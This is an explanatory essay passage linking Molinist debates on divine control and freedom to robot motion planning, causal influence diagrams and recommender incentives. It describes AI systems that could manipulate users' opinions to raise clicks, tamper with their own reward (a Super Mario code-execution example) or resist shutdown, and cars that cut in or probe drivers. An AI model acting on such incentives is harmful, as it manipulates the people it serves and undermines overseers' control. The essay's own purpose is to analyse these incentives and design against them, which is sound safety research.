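The planner therefore cannot change what Eve would freely do in any given circumstances, but her actual choice depends on which circumstances the planner selects, much as Ana's journey depended on the message. Molina's planner knows every such conditional, whereas Ana's agent had only estimates.

### The objection from extreme manipulation

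Critics such as William Hasker have long objected that a God who arranges people's circumstances to get particular choices from them is manipulating them, so they are not free. In 2009 Dean Zimmerman developed a stronger version of this objection, which Bergmann sets out and answers. If nothing explains why the conditionals are as they are, they might have followed very strange patterns. Perhaps Eve would refuse the fruit if specks of dust before the Big Bang had formed one pattern, and eat it if they had formed another. Perhaps the same is true of every possible person and every act open to them. God could then get anyone to do anything by arranging dust. Zimmerman finds it incredible that people would be free in such a world, and he argues that Molina's followers have to accept that it is possible.

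Bergmann treats the dust and total control as separate problems. For the dust, he suggests that God can obtain a free choice only through things that affect the person's state of mind, as the serpent affects Eve's. But God might still have total control through circumstances that affect people's minds.

Thomas Flint replied that Zimmerman had given no argument that total control is incompatible with freedom. Zimmerman had said he was tempted to think that freedom requires not being under someone else's complete control, but that he couldn't prove it. Flint also stressed that Eve has a power God lacks. If she freely eats when the serpent tempts her, she could have refused, and if she had, the conditional "If the serpent tempted Eve, she would freely eat" would have been false.

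Bergmann agrees with Flint and adds four replies of his own:

- For all we know, total control over every possible act is impossible, in which case Molina's followers needn't accept that such a world could exist.
- Total control over all possible free acts is no worse than control over all actual ones, which Molina's followers have always accepted. Zimmerman seems to agree. In Luke's Gospel a man gives up his donkey for Jesus to ride, and Zimmerman says that this man is free only if people under total control are free.
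- The word "manipulation" suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, which a perfectly good God would not have.
- Zimmerman is an open theist, someone who thinks that God does not know in advance what free people will do. But even a God like that could influence people far more skilfully than any parent or con artist, and might do so out of love.

The last two replies are about whether the control is wrong, whereas Zimmerman's objection is about whether the people under it are free. Unlike a con artist, Molina's planner can never be surprised. The comparison with the donkey's owner is more relevant, but either side can use it. Bergmann is inclined to think that the owner is free, and infers that people under total control are free as well. Someone who is sure that people under total control aren't free can infer that the owner isn't either. Without further argument, the two sides are left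 with conflicting intuitions.

### Climenhaga and Rubio's graphs

Climenhaga and Rubio offer a further argument. They represent facts as points in a graph and draw an arrow from one fact to another that it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop, because nothing can help to explain itself. On Molina's account, one chain of arrows runs as follows:

conditionals about Eve → God's knowledge of them → God's decision → Eve's circumstances → Eve's act

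The conditionals and God's decision both come before the act, and together they guarantee it. If Eve would eat when a serpent tempted her, and God arranges for a serpent to tempt her, then she eats. This guarantee needs an explanation. The act can't explain the earlier facts, because explanation runs from them to the act. So the earlier facts must fully explain the act, perhaps together with something that explains both them and the act. The same goes for everything else Eve does, including any thinking that leads her to eat.

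Their other premise is that a person does not act freely if the same facts fully explain both her act and everything she did that influenced it. They support this with three cases:

- God has set up a mechanism that will make Cuthbert buy an iguana if he doesn't decide to buy one himself. Cuthbert decides to buy one, so the mechanism never operates. He was bound to end up with an iguana, but nothing outside him fully explains his decision, so he acts freely.
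- Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum reason selfishly, and as a result he decides to kill White. The button explains both the killing and the reasoning behind it, so Plum does not act freely.
- Plum wants White dead but is afraid of losing his nerve, so he pays the neuroscientists to press the button. Plum now seems responsible for the death, because nothing else fully explains his decision to pay them.

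Flint's point that Eve could have made the conditional false does not answer this argument, which is about what explains her act, not what she had the power to do. Molina's defenders have also objected that earlier arguments of this type use "explains" in different senses at different steps. Climenhaga and Rubio reply that one chain can combine different kinds of explanation. Suppose a man bets a dollar that he can pick eight people who were all born on different days of the week. Mathematics explains why he loses, and losing causes him to pay, so mathematics helps explain the payment.

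A compatibilist can reject the premise about freedom, and Climenhaga and Rubio accept that their argument is aimed at libertarians. The argument also allows God to know the future in another way, in which Eve's eating explains God's knowledge that she will eat. That knowledge doesn't threaten her freedom, but God can't use it to decide whether to let the serpent tempt her, because it depends on what she does when tempted. Human planners rarely face this problem, because their evidence makes a person's choice likely without guaranteeing it.

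### Free acts and the chain of causation

Courts face a similar question when one person's conduct leads to harm through another person's free choice. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that lawyers generally trace a harm back through natural events but stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act that was meant to produce it. Suppose a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, that second person has caused it. An act breaks the causal chain only if it is fully voluntary, so a frightened person's attempt to escape usually doesn't break it, and neither does a small child's act.

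Someone who procures another person's act, for instance with a bribe, is an exception. Hart and Honoré thought that in such cases the second person understands what the first has said or done, treats it as a reason, and only then forms the intention to act. The second person therefore acts because of the first, but not the way a forest burns because of a cigarette. The first person also intends the second to act that way, except when merely giving advice. The second person's choice can be free and informed without relieving the first of responsibility. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), for example, an English court held that a theatre manager could sue a rival for persuading the singer Johanna Wagner to break her contract, even though breaking it was her own decision.

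A planner who gets Eve to eat by choosing the serpent does not fit this pattern, because Eve may not know that anyone chose it, and then she can't treat the choice as a reason. The planner's choice is more like giving her an opportunity. People who merely give others an opportunity to do wrong are usually liable only if they had a duty to guard against the wrong. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the court held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take care to keep thieves out.

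## Cars and robots that plan around people

A self-driving car that needs to change lanes has to predict whether the driver in the next lane will keep her speed or brake to make room. The car's movements affect her choice, but engineers often model it as independent of them because that makes planning easier.

### Four models of a nearby person

The simplest planner treats a person as a moving obstacle. It measures her position and speed, predicts she will keep moving the same way, and looks for a path that avoids her. This takes little computation, but the prediction is wrong as soon as she brakes or turns.

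Records of how people drive or walk can improve a planner's forecasts. The planner still forecasts before it plans, so its plan cannot change the forecast. Sun, Zhan and colleagues observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that this approach has led to conservative robots that always try to stay out of the way.

A response model changes the order. For each plan u_R that the robot might follow, the planner first works out what the person would do, u_H*(u_R), and only then scores the plan. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out the two steps:

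u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_H and R_R are the total rewards, or utilities, of the human and the robot. The human takes the robot's plan as fixed and maximizes her own total reward. The method fails if the planner is wrong about her reward, or if she is also trying to influence the robot.

In a full two-player game, the person and the robot each anticipate the other's plan, and neither knows exactly what the other wants. The planner has to solve for both sets of choices together. Dragan argues against attempting this because the computation is intractable, the game will usually have many equilibria with no sign of which one the person has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024) describes a compromise.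 Its planner starts with the person's ideal path, finds the robot's best reply, then the person's best reply to that, and repeats until the two paths settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

A car's choice can depend on whether it forecasts the other driver's behavior once, before comparing plans, or separately for each plan. Suppose merging now is worth 10 to the car if the other driver makes room and −100 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 2. When nobody is merging, she almost always keeps her speed, so a planner that uses that forecast for every plan will wait. If she would make room 98% of the time once the car began to merge, merging is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so a planner that forecasts her response to each plan will merge. But merging is better than waiting only if that probability is above about 93%. If the planner estimates 98% when the true figure is 90%, it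 will still merge, even though merging is then worth −1.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

A planner that forecasts people's movements before choosing the robot's path can fail in a dense crowd. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. One cause is uncertainty about where each person will go, because a planner that avoids everywhere anyone might be may have no path left.

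*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot given everyone's exact path would take highly evasive routes if its planner made no allowance for people's cooperation. If three people are walking abreast down a corridor towards such a robot and it waits by the wall, they will walk on without moving apart, as the planner forecast. They would make room if the robot came forward, but the planner doesn't account for this. Because the robot waits, it never gets the evidence that would correct its model.

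Trautman and colleagues predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so the forecast includes people making room for the robot. They tested this in 488 robot runs through dense crowds and concluded that safe and efficient navigation in such crowds depends on modeling cooperation.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes a complete standstill as only the extreme case. In thinner crowds or ordinary traffic, the same weakness can make a car creep across an intersection or a robot join a stream of pedestrians too quickly. One experiment found a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, but in another the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

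### Cars that plan for the driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a car planner around a model of how a human driver responds to the car. To get a reward function for the human driver, they first recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes this function as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars.

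The researchers found the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. They assumed that the driver's probability of taking a path is proportional to exp(R_H), so she is more likely to take a path with a higher reward but won't always take the best one. They chose the weights that made the recorded driving most probable.

The car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. To improve a plan, it calculates how a small change in its own actions would change its reward:

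dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's action, and the second is the indirect effect through the driver's response. If a planner forecasts the driver's behavior once and keeps that forecast fixed, the second term is zero.

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience took part in the simulator study. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. They encountered a car whose reward included an extra term for a particular effect on the driver, and a control car without that term. The planner found the manoeuvres in the middle column below by maximising the car's reward, without anyone programming them.

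| Extra term in the car's reward | What the car did | Result compared with the control car |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes slowly | Merged in front of her | Drivers went more slowly: F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| The driver moves left, or moves right | Blocked two lanes | Drivers moved to the intended side: F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

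The F and χ² figures measure how large each difference was relative to ordinary variation. If the extra term had no effect, differences this large would appear less than once in 10,000 such studies. The drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

Dragan describes the baseline in this study as a car that treats the person as an obstacle. Sadigh's more detailed account says the control car had the same basic reward without the extra term. The figures therefore show that the car could affect drivers when rewarded for doing so, but they don't measure the advantage of a response model over an obstacle model. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that a car with a response model was more efficient than one that treated the driver as a moving obstacle. In an example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues,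 the obstacle planner merges behind the driver, while the response planner merges ahead of her and relies on her to brake. The car also merged in front of people when it had no goal about them, simply to reach its own destination faster.

### Testing the driver model on a real motorway

All these results come from a simple simulator with one human driver at a time. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt the driver model and tested it on drone recordings of German motorways. They tried to fit it separately to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left, and succeeded with 3,279. They then ran each fitted model in the situation it had been fitted to, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.

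Although every human driver had changed lanes safely, the model did so in only 40.2% of cases. It collided with another car in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0% and stayed in its lane in 18.1%. It planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of these failures, and Siebinga and colleagues didn't test a complete car controller. Still, a car that used such forecasts would often brake or swerve to avoid collisions that wouldn't have happened. A planner that relies on people's responses needs to be tested on data from real traffic, because success in a simulator doesn't show that it can predict those responses on the road.

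### Charging the car for inconvenience

More accurate models would not make the car considerate. Sun and colleagues point out that as planners have got better at using people's responses, cars have begun to cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first. They propose adding a courtesy term to the cost that the car minimises:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's baseline cost)

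The baseline is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much her inconvenience counts. Suppose cutting in costs the car 2 and raises the driver's cost from a baseline of 1 to 5, while dropping behind costs the car 4 and leaves her at 1. Cutting in then has a total cost of 2 + 4λ, so the car drops behind if λ is above 0.5. The inconvenience term is never negative, so the car gains nothing from making her better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this by citing research that found people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

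In their simulations, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged, and the human driver braked less. When she was going a little faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her. It also waited in the middle of an intersection for her to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned at once and made her brake.

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the car is absent, the car does all it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as it was. In those lane changes and left turns the choice made no difference, because the driver would have kept her speed under all three. It mattered when she was turning right and the car was approaching from her left. With the car absent or helping, she could have turned immediately, so under those baselines the courteous car slowed down for her. If the car had carried on as it was, she would have had to slow down anyway,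 so under that baseline going first added nothing to the courtesy term, and the car went first. The baseline works like a right of way, because the driver counts as worse off only if she does worse than she would have under it.

A courteous car may still influence what people do. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The researchers had programmed it to be courteous only to an oncoming human driver. With a high enough λ, it first backed up to stop the car behind it from pulling out, so that the oncoming driver could pass undisturbed.

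They also tested whether people drive this way, using 153 real lane changes on a Californian highway. They fitted one model with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of these, and planned paths for the other 53. The paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the ones the drivers took. Sun and colleagues think copying human drivers may not be the right way to set λ, and they have no general method for choosing it.

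An automated car can consider the other driver without slowing itself down. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) had 21 people drive on a simulated highway where a person and an automated car each had to merge into the other's lane. They varied how much weight the car gave to the person's reward, and both cars merged faster when the weights were balanced. But a robot that always puts others first may freeze, so Geldenbott and Leung limit how much it will inconvenience itself. Their planner also makes the robot turn early to show people which side it will pass on.

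Experiments with human drivers also suggest that yielding to people isn't always best. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a virtual-reality study of intersections where it was unclear who should go first. One car used data from human driving to respond to the other driver, while the others either always yielded or never yielded. People had better experiences with the responsive car.

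### Influencing people to learn their goals

One set of weights can't describe every driver. In a later version of Sadigh's planner, the car keeps probabilities for different kinds of driver, such as attentive and distracted, and updates them as it watches the person drive. It also gets a reward for reducing its uncertainty:

reward = λ × (uncertainty now − uncertainty after the driver responds) + ordinary driving reward

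Here λ sets the value of information. The planner measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. This gives the car a reason to edge into the next lane and observe how the driver there responds. An attentive driver will probably brake, and if the driver doesn't react, the car can move back. Sadigh and colleagues (2018) found that such probing identified driver types much better than passive observation did. I. J. Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence has no downside, but probing has downsides for both the car and the other driver, who may have to brake.

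Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, extend this idea to whole tasks. A person making pancakes and a person making muffins both start by mixing batter, so a robot cannot tell from the mixing which they are making. The next step differs between the two goals, and Ghose and colleagues call such a moment a critical decision point. To find one, the robot predicts the person's next action under each possible goal, measures how much each pair of predictions differs, and adds up the differences. It then simulates sequences of its own and the person's future actions, and picks its next action to balance progress on the task against information about the goal. It might mix the batter itself so that the person reaches the revealing step sooner.

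Suppose the robot starts with even odds that a person is making pancakes or muffins. Its model gives someone making pancakes a 90% chance of reaching for a frying pan, and someone making muffins a 10% chance. If the person reaches for the pan, the probability that they are making pancakes rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and with physical robots. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with, and in hide-and-seek the robot caught the hider sooner. The robot has to start with a complete list of possible goals, and the method assumes that the person won't change goals partway through. The model doesn't fit someone who comes into the kitchen undecided, or who changes plans because the batter is already mixed.

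### Why steering on the road seems acceptable

Human drivers influence one another in these ways all the time, and few people object to someone edging politely into a gap. One reason is that the influence is visible. A driver can see the car moving over and decide whether to let it in, whereas Eve may not know that anyone chose the serpent. The influence is also mutual, because the driver can hold her speed and make the car wait. And it is limited, because it changes her speed or lane for a few seconds, not what she wants. Sadigh's planner even treats the driver's reward as fixed whatever the car does, so it can't find plans that work by changing that reward.

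These conditions can fail even on the road. If a robot car cuts in so close that a human driver must brake or crash, she can see what it is doing but cannot reasonably refuse. When a car brakes to test whether she is paying attention, she sees the braking but not its purpose. Influence also becomes less mutual when one company controls many cars. Sun and colleagues treat all the robot cars under common control as a single agent, and a driver surrounded by such cars could do little to make them give way. In hide-and-seek, the robot uses what a person reveals against them, which is acceptable largely because they agreed to play.

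The justification is weakest when the planner manages traffic as a whole. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes controlling the routes of many autonomous cars so that human drivers, each looking for the quickest way, spread out and reduce congestion. In simulations of a related scheme, some autonomous cars took slower routes for the common good. Average delays in the best arrangement were about a quarter of those in the worst arrangement where everyone chose selfishly. Drivers could benefit a great deal, but they would see only the traffic, not the plan behind it, and one driver could do little to change that plan. A city would have to defend the plan by appealing to the shorter journeys or to public consent, since drivers could not refuse it as they can refuse to let a car merge.

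## Influence diagrams and the gain from controlling a choice

Ana's agent and Sadigh's car both gained by influencing a person's choice, which in turn affected the agent's score. We can look for this pattern in a causal influence diagram, a graph of cause and effect, without knowing any of the probabilities.

### Drawing a decision

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what an AI system will do if it is good at maximising its objective. Their diagrams have three kinds of node:

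- A decision node is something the agent chooses.
- A utility node is part of what the agent is trying to maximise. No arrows lead out of it.
- A structure node is anything else, such as the weather or another person's choice.

Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides.

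Ana's diagram has four nodes. If the agent can only reserve a seat or not, and can't see her luggage, the arrows are:

luggage → journey → score

decision → score

If the agent can see the luggage, the diagram also has an information link from luggage to decision. If the agent can send the message about parking, we can treat the message and the reservation as one decision with four options, and add an arrow from decision to journey.

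The graph contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model adds them by giving every node except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and one exogenous variable. The exogenous variables are independent of one another and represent everything the modeller left out. The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

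For Ana's journey, the exogenous variable could be a whole number from 1 to 100, drawn at random each day. If she gets the message, she takes the train when the number is 90 or less. If she doesn't, she takes the train when it is 10 or less on luggage days, and 60 or less on other days. These rules give the same probabilities as before. Unlike the probabilities alone, they also determine what Ana would have done on the same day if the agent had acted differently.

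### Forecasting and steering on the graph

A choice is exogenous to the agent if no directed path (a route that follows the arrows) leads from the agent's decision to that choice. Ana's journey is exogenous until the agent can send messages. Letting Amazon's warehouse agent set prices would likewise add an arrow from the agent's decision to customer demand.

Forecasting depends on information links. The value of information of a variable is how much the agent's best expected utility would rise if it could observe that variable before deciding. For Ana's luggage, this was 1.76 when the agent couldn't send messages. An observation can have value only if it adds information to the agent's other observations about a utility the agent can affect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends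 how many calories to eat. A step count helps the system because steps are evidence of physical activity, but an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count adds no further information.

A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the agent's decision. The agent need not observe the variable. If longer trips cause Ana to bring luggage, the agent's reservations will respond to the length of her trip, although it sees only the luggage. Such responses can be unwelcome. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attended, so an accurate predictor may have to respond to race without observing it. Gender is unrelated to grades in the example, so the predictor can ignore it. To find possible response incentives, we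 delete the information links that can't help the agent and look for a directed path from the variable to the decision.

Steering requires a path out of the decision, through the person's choice, to the agent's utility.

| | The choice affects the agent's score | The choice does not affect the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision affects the choice | Steering may pay | Any influence is a side effect |
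| The agent's decision does not affect the choice | Forecasting may pay, but steering is impossible | The choice matters at most as evidence |

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent may gain from controlling something it has no power over. Suppose it can see Ana's luggage but can't send messages. If it could make her leave the luggage at home, it would reserve every day and earn 6 instead of 5.76. Decision analysts would say that the luggage has positive value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that value of control is a poor guide to behaviour. By that measure, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it cannot bring that about.

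An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent has both a use for influencing a variable and a means of doing so. Let X_d be the value that X would have if the agent's decision were d. Let U_{X_d} be the agent's total utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision it actually made. Given what the agent has observed, written pa, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d makes

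E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects X separately from how the decision affects everything else. The incentive exists if that choice would change the agent's expected utility.

The agent's best plan for Ana is to send the message and reserve, which is worth 8. To test for an incentive on her journey, we keep the reservation and the cost of the message, but let her travel as she would have without the message. The plan is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 on luggage days and 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on other days. Both differ from 8, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on Ana's journey.

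Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows where such incentives are possible. A diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the functions and probabilities produces the incentive.

For the first half of the proof, suppose there is no such path. Then either no path leads from the decision to X, so a different decision would not change X, or no path leads from X to utility, so changing X would not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, whatever the numbers.

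Second, suppose there is a path. One example is enough to show that an incentive is possible. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each node on the path copy the node before it, and set everything else to 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, that 0 would pass down the path and the utility would be 0. Because changing X in this way changes the utility, there is an incentive on X.

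Carey and colleagues apply the test to a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in an exam. Putting the lecture online may affect attendance, which affects exam results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the diagram has no path from the lecturer's decision to illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control it.

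### A recommender that gains by changing opinions

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses a series of posts to show someone and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising posts to make people click more predictably. The diagram includes these paths:

original opinions → system's model of those opinions → posts

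posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The posts also affect clicks directly, and the original opinions affect the influenced ones. The first path carries information to the decision, so the system can forecast what the user will like. The second lets the system gain by changing the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the same danger in recommenders: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

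Suppose the system can choose between ten mild posts and ten angry ones, with these expected clicks:

| Posts | Clicks if the user's opinions stayed as they were | Clicks after the posts have had their effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 3 |
| Angry | 2 | 5 |

A system that earns utility from actual clicks will show the angry posts. If the user's opinions stayed as the mild posts would leave them, the angry posts would earn only 2, so the system gains from them only by changing the user's opinions.

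Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences to make the prediction. The posts still change the user's opinions, but there is no longer a path from those opinions to the system's utility. The system now compares 3 predicted clicks with 2 and shows the mild posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like. The company gives up two clicks per series. Goals that leave out effects passing through a chosen variable are called path-specific objectives.

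The remedy depends on what the prediction model has learned. If it learned from people who had already read a run of angry posts, it might predict 5 clicks for the angry series, and the original incentive would return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a slightly different goal, which counts the clicks a user would have given after seeing posts that change nobody's preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks, because real users have seen the real posts, so designers must infer them using assumptions about how preferences change.

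### Influence the criterion does not separate or detect

An agent can have an incentive to influence a choice without having an incentive to manipulate it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that tries to get someone to watch something and knows whether they want comedy or drama. It can show what the viewer wants or something addictive, and either way the viewer watches. Both policies earn the same utility and work through the same path from the recommendation to the viewer's choice. We can tell them apart by imagining a viewer whom addictive content didn't tempt. The helpful policy would work as well as before, but the addictive one would fail. That test needs a model of why people watch, which the diagram's arrows alone don't provide.

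The method also ignores side effects. Suppose the user would have clicked on 3.5 of the angry posts, instead of 2, even with opinions unchanged. The redesigned recommender would then show the angry posts, and the user's opinions would shift as before. The system would have no instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because it gains nothing from the shift, but the user would be no better off. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew he would destroy it.

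Carey therefore defines a broader "impact incentive", which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. A diagram admits one whenever the agent's decision affects both the variable and some utility, even along separate paths. This covers the recommender's side effect, but also nearly everything else the agent can affect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader definition of influence incentives for the same reason, since some influence on people's preferences would count as accidental under the narrower one.

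### What a path does not prove

The theorem is more useful for ruling incentives out than for confirming them. Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, but with one the incentive may be large, tiny or absent. Ana's luggage shows the same problem with response incentives. The diagram allows a response incentive on the luggage, and the agent does respond to it when it can't send the message. When it can, its best plan is the same every day, so it gains nothing from seeing the luggage. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often a possible incentive is a real one.

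The definition also assumes an optimal agent. A weak recommender may never discover that angry posts earn more clicks, but a more capable one trained on the same objective might discover it. Good behaviour by the weak system is therefore poor evidence that the more capable one will behave well.

### Who draws the graph

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst has to know what causes what. They think this is easier for AI systems than in many other fields, because some of the arrows follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. But a capable agent may find causal paths that the designers didn't draw. Players of *Super Mario* have shown that the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, and Everitt and colleagues warned in 2019 that an agent could in principle use this to change its own reward.

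The agent's own model can leave out arrows too. The robots that froze in crowds used models with no arrow from their own movements to those of pedestrians. Ward and colleagues point out that a structural causal influence model can represent either the world or an agent's beliefs about it. An analyst needs the graph of the robot's beliefs to work out what it is trying to do, and the graph of the world to predict how it will affect people.

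*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) proposes that language-model agents draw their own influence diagrams. The agent lists the outside factors, its available actions and its objectives, uses the resulting diagram to choose what to do, and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, but they may not notice an influence that the agent left out.

Two correct diagrams of the same system can lead to different conclusions about what an agent has an incentive to control. Carey discusses an agent that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that maximises reward, its action changes the future state of the world, which affects its reward, so it has an incentive to control that state. We can also draw only its last step, choosing the highest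 estimate. The path then runs straight from the action to the estimate, and the future state is a side effect. This second diagram shows no incentive to control the future state, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks also replaces a real outcome with an estimate. This remedy works only if the estimate leaves out how changing the user would affect clicks. Q-learning estimates include such effects, because they estimate what follows from each action.

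### Several decisions and several people

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision. That is enough for an agent that chooses a whole policy at the start, but an agent that acts repeatedly may have an incentive at one step only because of what it does at another. In Carey's example, a lock with two dials opens only if both are set to 9, so the agent has an incentive to control the second dial only if it sets the first to 9. Analysts must therefore say whether they mean an incentive that exists under every policy, under every optimal policy, or under at least one. The path test can still rule out all three if we treat the agent's other decisions as chance events.

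*MONA* (2025) applies the test step by step to a method for training agents. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, since they all count towards its total reward. A MONA agent's objective at each step includes only that step's rewards, one of which reflects approval of the action, so it has no incentive to control later states.

Another difficulty is that the other people in the diagram may also be planning. In matching pennies, neither player sees the other's coin before choosing, so the diagram has no arrow between the coins. But if the opponent learns how the forecaster usually plays, the forecaster's policy will affect the opponent's choice. Carey warns that such effects can create incentives that a single-agent diagram would rule out, and he leaves a full analysis of multi-agent cases to future work.

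### Carey's assessment

Carey thinks incentive models have organised the subject well. Tampering with a reward, manipulating a user and resisting shutdown had looked like separate problems, and researchers can now describe each as an instrumental control incentive on some part of the world. He calls the models' use in building systems only a partial success, because few researchers had tried the ideas in experiments by 2024.

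One reason is that the method mainly suits experts who know what affects what but not by how much. Someone who knows less can't draw the graph, and someone with plentiful experimental data may be able to measure the behaviour directly. Some situations also don't fit a fixed graph, because what can happen later depends on what happened earlier.

Designers may find it hard to take the graph from the AI system itself. Carey discusses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent able to do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something of the environment's causal structure. But he points out that real systems don't cope with every change, and that what they have learned may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or alter it.

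Measuring the strength of an incentive is harder still. The formula for Ana compares the actual outcome with one in which the agent pays for the message but she travels as if it had never been sent. No experiment can produce both on the same day, so an estimate has to rely on assumptions that experiments can't fully test. When the graph has no path through the person's choice, designers can rule out the incentive without measuring anything.

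## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on people's reactions

The recommender that earned extra clicks by making people angry was a made-up example. Researchers have also trained working algorithms on people's reactions to see whether the algorithms find such strategies by themselves. Nearly all these experiments use simulated people, because it would be wrong to let a system practise manipulation on real ones. Experiments with real people on social media instead test whether changing a feed changes its readers.

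### How a click predictor can change its audience

Suppose a company scores a news recommender on how accurately it predicts what people will click. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where a learning system's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A recommender can cause this by changing who its users are, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what the remaining readers want. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen.

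An incentive to change the audience may exist without the system acting on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a recommender that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation gets no information about how today's articles affect tomorrow's readers. But a routine change to the training method can reveal the incentive, even though the company still scores the system the same way.

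They demonstrated this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are these:

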